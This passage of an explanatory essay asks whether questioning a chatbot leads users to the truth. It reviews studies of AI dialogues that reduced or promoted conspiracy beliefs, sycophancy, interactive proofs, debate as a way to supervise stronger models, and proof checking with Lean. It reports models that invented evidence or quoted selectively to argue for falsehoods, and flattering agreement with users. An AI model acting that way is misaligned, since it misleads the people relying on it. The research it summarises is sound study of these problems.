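Users' preferences can in turn affect the models. Bo and colleagues write that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

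### Dialogues that weakened false beliefs

The best evidence that talking to a model can make people more accurate comes from a study of people who believed conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The researchers gave these answers to GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to argue each person out of the belief. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated subject.

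Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later, while the control group hardly changed. In the original data, 27 per cent of the first experiment's treatment group ended below the midpoint of a scale from definitely false to definitely true. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the study's data in September 2026, which lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the average reduction in belief remained about 20 per cent.

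According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker reviewed claims the model had made and rated 99.2 per cent of them true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false. But those claims were about famous conspiracy theories, which are far better documented than the opening of a small railway, so a model may be less accurate on a subject like that.

These participants could ask questions, but the model had a side to argue, so the exchange was closer to a debate than to a user cross-examining a witness. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which parts of the exchange mattered. In one experiment, 1,290 people talked to GPT-4 under eight conditions. The standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Neither telling participants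 in advance that the model would try to change their minds nor halving the length of its replies made a detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points.

The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested the effect of the conversation itself. The full dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's stated reasons by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. The researchers estimated that the single message had 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 per cent. The later rounds may have helped somewhat, but one reply that addressed the person's evidence produced most of the benefit.

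This suggests that the historian should ask early for the case against 1868 and give the model the evidence that makes the date seem plausible. She can still keep her opinion to herself, as advised, by presenting the evidence as something from a guidebook and asking what is wrong with it.

### The same dialogue in support of a falsehood

A good argument against a false belief makes the user more accurate, but users also need to resist good arguments for false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of these theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory.

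The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In every row except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
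| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Depending on its instructions, GPT-4o as released raised or lowered belief by about the same amount. So a change of mind after a conversation is hardly any evidence that the new belief is more accurate. Participants' opinions of the arguments were no better a guide. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories 4.11 out of 5 and those against 3.84, and those who heard the case for a theory came away with more trust in AI.

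GPT-5.2 complied with only 21 per cent of the requests to promote a theory. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points even among people whose model was instructed to raise it. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three models in the experiment complied at least 88 per cent of the time.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information reduced the harm. False claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent of those it made in support of the theories, and in about 15 per cent of conversations it did not argue for the theory at all. Belief still rose slightly on average, because a model can mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot misled in much the same way when it could choose which true reports to pass on. A user who checks each statement separately may find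 nothing wrong and still reach a false conclusion.

On some measures, the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, while arguments in favour moved 7 per cent that far. People also became much less willing to share posts supporting a theory after hearing the case against it, while the case in favour had little effect on what they would share.

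False beliefs from these conversations were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, if the model had argued for a theory, the researchers then told the participant that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 per cent to 99, then fell to 10. But the researchers knew which conversation had been misleading, and a user with two persuasive, contradictory chats would still have to find that out.

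The historian's chatbot presumably has no instructions to deceive her about railways, but these experiments suggest that the reasons it gives for a false date could still convince her.

### What knowledge adds

Most of these participants were not knowledgeable users, in that they could seldom check the model's claims against something they already knew. Doctors can, but Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study they cite, radiologists with an AI system read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without one, and the system alone again did better.

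Experts can make a good model's answers worse by overruling it when it is right, much as a model can by dropping a right answer when a user objects. Experts are less likely to make this mistake when they can check a particular claim, as Scott Aaronson did, than when they rely on a sense that the answer is wrong.

The programming study found no sign that students who knew more machine learning learned more from the chatbots or were better at noticing sycophancy. But it had only 24 students, all novices, so it could easily have missed such an effect. Regular use of chatbots did seem to protect students. The study measured how confidently they held correct beliefs on a scale from −100 to 100. The agreeing chatbot lowered this score by about 22 points, and heavy use of chatbots offset about 17 of those points.

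Frequent users of AI were also harder to persuade in the four conspiracy experiments, as were people with more education, though to a smaller extent. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. The researchers measured persuasion by the gap in belief between people who heard a case for a theory and similar people who heard the case against it. A small gap may mean that people resist bad arguments or that they ignore good ones, so these results don't show that frequent users are better at telling good arguments from bad.

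None of these experiments compares experts who question a model at length with experts who look the answer up. The medical trial comes closest, but its participants were members of the public, and those who used their usual sources named relevant conditions more often than those who used a chatbot. Experts might do better with a chatbot than the public did, because they know which details to mention and can rule out some of its suggestions. But they would probably also be better at searching, so they might gain just as much from looking the answer up.

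A direct test would give specialists questions slightly outside their knowledge, whose answers the researchers had already checked. One group would question a chatbot for ten minutes without other sources, another would search for ten minutes, and a third would accept the chatbot's first answer. If one group got 70 per cent of answers right and another got 80 per cent, researchers would need about 290 independent answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers per group.

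## Forms of questioning that do carry a guarantee

A trial can show how often questioning has worked, but it can't guarantee that questioning will work. Computer scientists have proved that, for certain questions, a kind of exchange called an interactive proof does carry a guarantee, even when the answerer is far cleverer than the questioner and tries to deceive them. An honest answerer can convince the questioner of a true claim, and any answerer has only a small, known probability of convincing them of a false one.

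### Telling two maps apart

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like a railway map that shows only stations and connections. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the stations on one map turns it into the other. Someone can prove that two maps are isomorphic by listing the new names. Proving that no renaming works is harder, because even 20 stations allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings.

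When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), nobody knew of a written proof of such a difference that was always short enough to check. They showed that a short conversation is enough:

1. The questioner secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two maps.
2. She renames its stations at random and shows the answerer the result.
3. The answerer has to name the map she started from.

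If the maps differ, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and an answerer with enough computing power will always identify which one. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so no answerer can do better than guess. A false claim that the maps differ therefore has a 1/2 chance of surviving one round and a (1/2)²⁰ chance, less than one in a million, of surviving 20.

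The coin toss is essential because, as explained in lecture notes on *zero-knowledge interactive proofs*, a questioner who used no randomness could learn nothing from the conversation that a written proof couldn't show. The answerer could predict every question and write out all the answers beforehand.

### How much such questioning can settle

In 1987 researchers had reasons to think that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones, according to the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*. That changed within a month at the end of 1989, when a series of results led to Adi Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE, which means that two sets of yes-or-no questions are identical. IP is the set that an interactive proof can settle. PSPACE is the set that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length),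 however long it takes.

One question in the set is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A questioner who could never work through all the possible games could still get the right answer from an untrusted machine that had worked through them.

The technique behind the theorem resembles catching a witness in a lie. Suppose the answerer claims that a formula f, added up over every way of setting 100 switches to 0 or 1, gives the total S. There are about 10³⁰ settings, so the questioner can't do the sum. Suppose also that f is a polynomial in which no switch appears to a power above three. She proceeds as follows:

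1. She asks for the total as a polynomial g(x) in the first switch, with the other 99 already added up, and checks that g(0) + g(1) = S. If S is false, g can't be the true polynomial, because the true one would give the true total.
2. She picks a number r at random from a million possibilities and asks the answerer to defend g(r) as the total when the first switch has the value r. Two different polynomials with no power above x³ are equal for at most three values of x. The new claim is therefore false too, except with a probability of at most three in a million.
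3. She does the same with each remaining switch. In the end every switch has a fixed value, and the answerer's last claim is about a single value of f, which she can calculate herself.

Each false claim almost always forces the answerer to make another, until one is simple enough to check. A false total therefore goes undetected with probability at most 100 × 3/1,000,000, or 0.03 per cent. By contrast, a language model can give a false date for a railway without having to make any other false claim.

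### What the historian's chat lacks

| What the guarantee requires | In the test with two maps | In the historian's chat |
|---|---|---|
| A precise claim | No renaming turns one map into the other | "The railway came in 1868" could refer to the first train or the official opening |
| Secret random choices | The answerer can't see the coin toss | The model sees everything she has typed, and her next question is often predictable |
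| Answers she can check | She knows which map she scrambled | She can check a few, such as the date of the hotel |

She can easily make the claim precise by asking about the first public passenger train. She could also write a long list of follow-up questions, pick some at random and ask the model each of those in a new conversation.

The historian's main difficulty is checking the answers. She can check only a few, and a model that gets all of those right can still be wrong about the railway. In the test with the maps, apart from lucky guesses, the answerer can keep getting the questions right only if the claim is true. The historian has no figure equivalent to the one-half chance of a lucky guess, so she can't calculate that the probability of error is small after 20 questions.

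### Checks that a person carries out

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what a person would need to question a language model with a guarantee. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser turns this claim into a list of requirements, for instance that Lee's keynote doesn't overlap with Lee's panel. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw from the J requirements has at least a 1 in J chance of finding one, whatever the model replies.

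The organiser can make mistakes too. If she carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q, then the check as she performs it passes a false claim with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

She starts with a score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after every pass. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it if the score reaches 1/δ. Her chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also limits how often the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations becomes certain of a falsehood.

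With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5 per cent, q̄ is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passes. She would do better to give up random questions and check every requirement twice. That takes only 200 checks and, if her mistakes are independent, leaves a 1 per cent chance of missing a given conflict. The 332 rounds could also lead her to reject a good schedule. If any mistake might raise a false alarm, her chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9³³², which is practically zero.

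Random questions work much better when a single error would show up in many of the possible checks. Zhang and colleagues' other example is Freivalds' method for testing whether multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. The questioner picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and it exposes a wrong C at least half the time. With q = 1/2 and c still 0.9, six passes bring the risk below 5 per cent.

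Nobody has yet measured c for people questioning a language model in this way. Zhang and colleagues instead report dialogues in which one model challenged another without using any check of known strength. On graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of the right first answers from the larger Sonnet 4.6 and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. On a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the right ones and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. Its approval was good evidence that an answer was right on the first test but not on the second, and a user who saw only the verdicts couldn't have known whether to rely on them.

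### When two honest parties must agree

In 1976, Robert Aumann considered a conversation under much more favorable conditions. Two people start with the same beliefs, learn different things and reason perfectly by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that if each knows the probability the other now gives to some event, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

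That theorem doesn't show how long they would have to talk. Scott Aaronson gave an upper limit in 2005. However complicated the subject is, they can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ). *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes and extends this result.

Two people can reach this kind of agreement without answering the question, even when they could answer it by sharing what they know. Suppose each tosses a coin and looks only at her own, and the question is whether the coins match. Each puts the probability at 50 per cent, so they agree immediately, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Aumann's theorem also holds when the shared starting beliefs are wrong. Two perfect reasoners who began by trusting the same guidebook could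 agree on 1868 and be mistaken.

Collina and colleagues showed that two parties can reach agreement and become more accurate without reasoning perfectly, if both are calibrated in a particular way. They consider a long series of cases, such as patients whom a doctor and a predictive model both assess. For each patient, the two take turns giving a probability of illness until their estimates are close, and the outcome is then revealed. Each party's estimates must be right on average, given the other's latest estimate. For example, if the doctor meets this condition, half of the patients for whom the model gives 70 per cent and the doctor then gives 50 per cent turn out to have the illness.

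In those cases the doctor's estimate has an average squared error of 0.25, while the model's has 0.25 + 0.2², or 0.29. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous estimate by d lowers the average squared error by d². As long as more than a share δ of the conversations still have a gap above ε, another round lowers the average squared error over all the conversations by at least δε². That average starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. For 90 per cent of conversations to end within 10 percentage points, the worst-case limit is 1,000 rounds, far more than in a chat of three or four questions.

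A sycophantic chatbot that only repeats the historian's estimates can't meet the condition unless those estimates are already right on average. Collina and colleagues give a procedure that can make any predictive model meet the condition by learning from the outcomes of past conversations. A hospital may collect thousands of outcomes, but the historian has only one railway. She would also have to be calibrated herself. Even then, the guarantee would apply to average accuracy over many cases, so it would not establish whether this particular date was right.

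### Adding an opponent

Instead of questioning one model, the historian could have two argue against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, which they called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their own. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. In their first small experiment, described in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, two models argued over which digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal pixels to a weaker model acting as judge. The judge was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when it saw random pixels. Early tests with people were less successful. In a 2022 study, arguments for the different answers did not help people answer difficult multiple-choice questions.

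Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success. Human judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. Their GPT-4-Turbo advisers could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. Judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with a single adviser that answered questions, and 88 per cent when two advisers debated.

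The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 74 per cent of the cases where judges with one adviser chose wrongly, they had failed to get the key evidence out of it. The adviser quoted passages that suited its answer and avoided the others, even when questioned. In a debate, an opponent could quote the missing passage. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the debate, so the improvement came from having an opponent rather than from cross-examination.

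The quotation marker also mattered. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. If two copies of a chatbot debated 1868 against 1859 from memory, the historian would likewise have no way to tell whether either copy had invented its evidence. And if the model had learned only 1868, the copy defending the correct date might have no evidence to offer.

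Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject about which people already had strong views. Participants judged claims before and after talking to GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, which again took its side at random, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

That small average change hides two large ones. The published counts give these results for the single adviser:

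| What the adviser argued for | Judges right before | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 62% | 84% |
| A falsehood | 61% | 37% |

Experiments that make the single adviser lie half the time probably exaggerate how much an opponent would add to an everyday chat, because an ordinary chatbot doesn't choose its side at random. If an adviser was right 70 per cent of the time and people responded to it as these judges responded to theirs, they would be right about 70 per cent of the time, the same as with debate. With an adviser that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would be right about 82 per cent of the time, which is better than with debate but worse than if they simply believed the adviser. People might well come to trust such an adviser more than these judges did.

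*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even after a debate people did only a little better than that. The final gap between the two groups could also easily be due to chance, since each had fewer than 100 people.

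When models acted as judges, the effect of debate varied widely. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent and lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In panels of identical models that discussed the debates they had read, a judge outvoted by the others gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an opponent helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two combinations,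 the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. Those judges also checked the solution less often than they had without a critic.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the advice drawn from them is sensible. If the historian asks a second model to criticise the date, the criticism is useful to the extent that she looks into it. She probably doesn't need a long debate, since removing the later rounds made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

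Some judges may do better if the advisers try to settle their differences. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this format beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did about 3 points worse for stronger ones. In the Quanta article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected more broadly that the tests used questions with clearly right and wrong answers. Debate might help less where the answer depends on nuance.

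### Letting a program check the proof

For a formal proof, the questioner can replace the human judge with a computer program. For example, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. It said that any two corners of a polyhedron are joined by a path along the edges whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that the disproof had passed Lean, a program that checks proofs.

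Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who or what wrote it. If only one in a thousand of a model's attempts is valid, Lean rejects the other 999, and the one it accepts is as sound as any other valid proof. An unreliable model wastes time but doesn't make the verdict less reliable. A confident tone, which might persuade a person or another chatbot reviewing the proof, has no effect on Lean.

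Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal theorem may still not match the claim people had in mind. If the formal definition of a polyhedron accidentally allowed some other kind of shape, Lean could accept a valid proof that left the real conjecture open. A mathematician therefore needs to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

A few everyday questions carry a similar guarantee. A calculator can check a sum, a text search can show whether a quotation is in a document, and a simple program can look for clashes in a timetable. Running code shows whether it works on the inputs tried, but not on others.

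Most questions people ask chatbots have no such checker. No program can certify a chatbot's answer about what is causing a rash, whether a used car is a good buy, or why a friend has stopped calling. These questions may have true answers, but the evidence has to be gathered from the world and is often incomplete. For other questions, such as whether an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, people may not even agree on what would make an answer correct.

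The date of the railway is the same kind of case as the rash and the car. A proof checker could confirm that if the station hotel opened in 1861 for passengers already arriving by train, the line didn't first open in 1868. It couldn't confirm when the hotel opened or whom it served, so the historian would still have to look for the newspaper.
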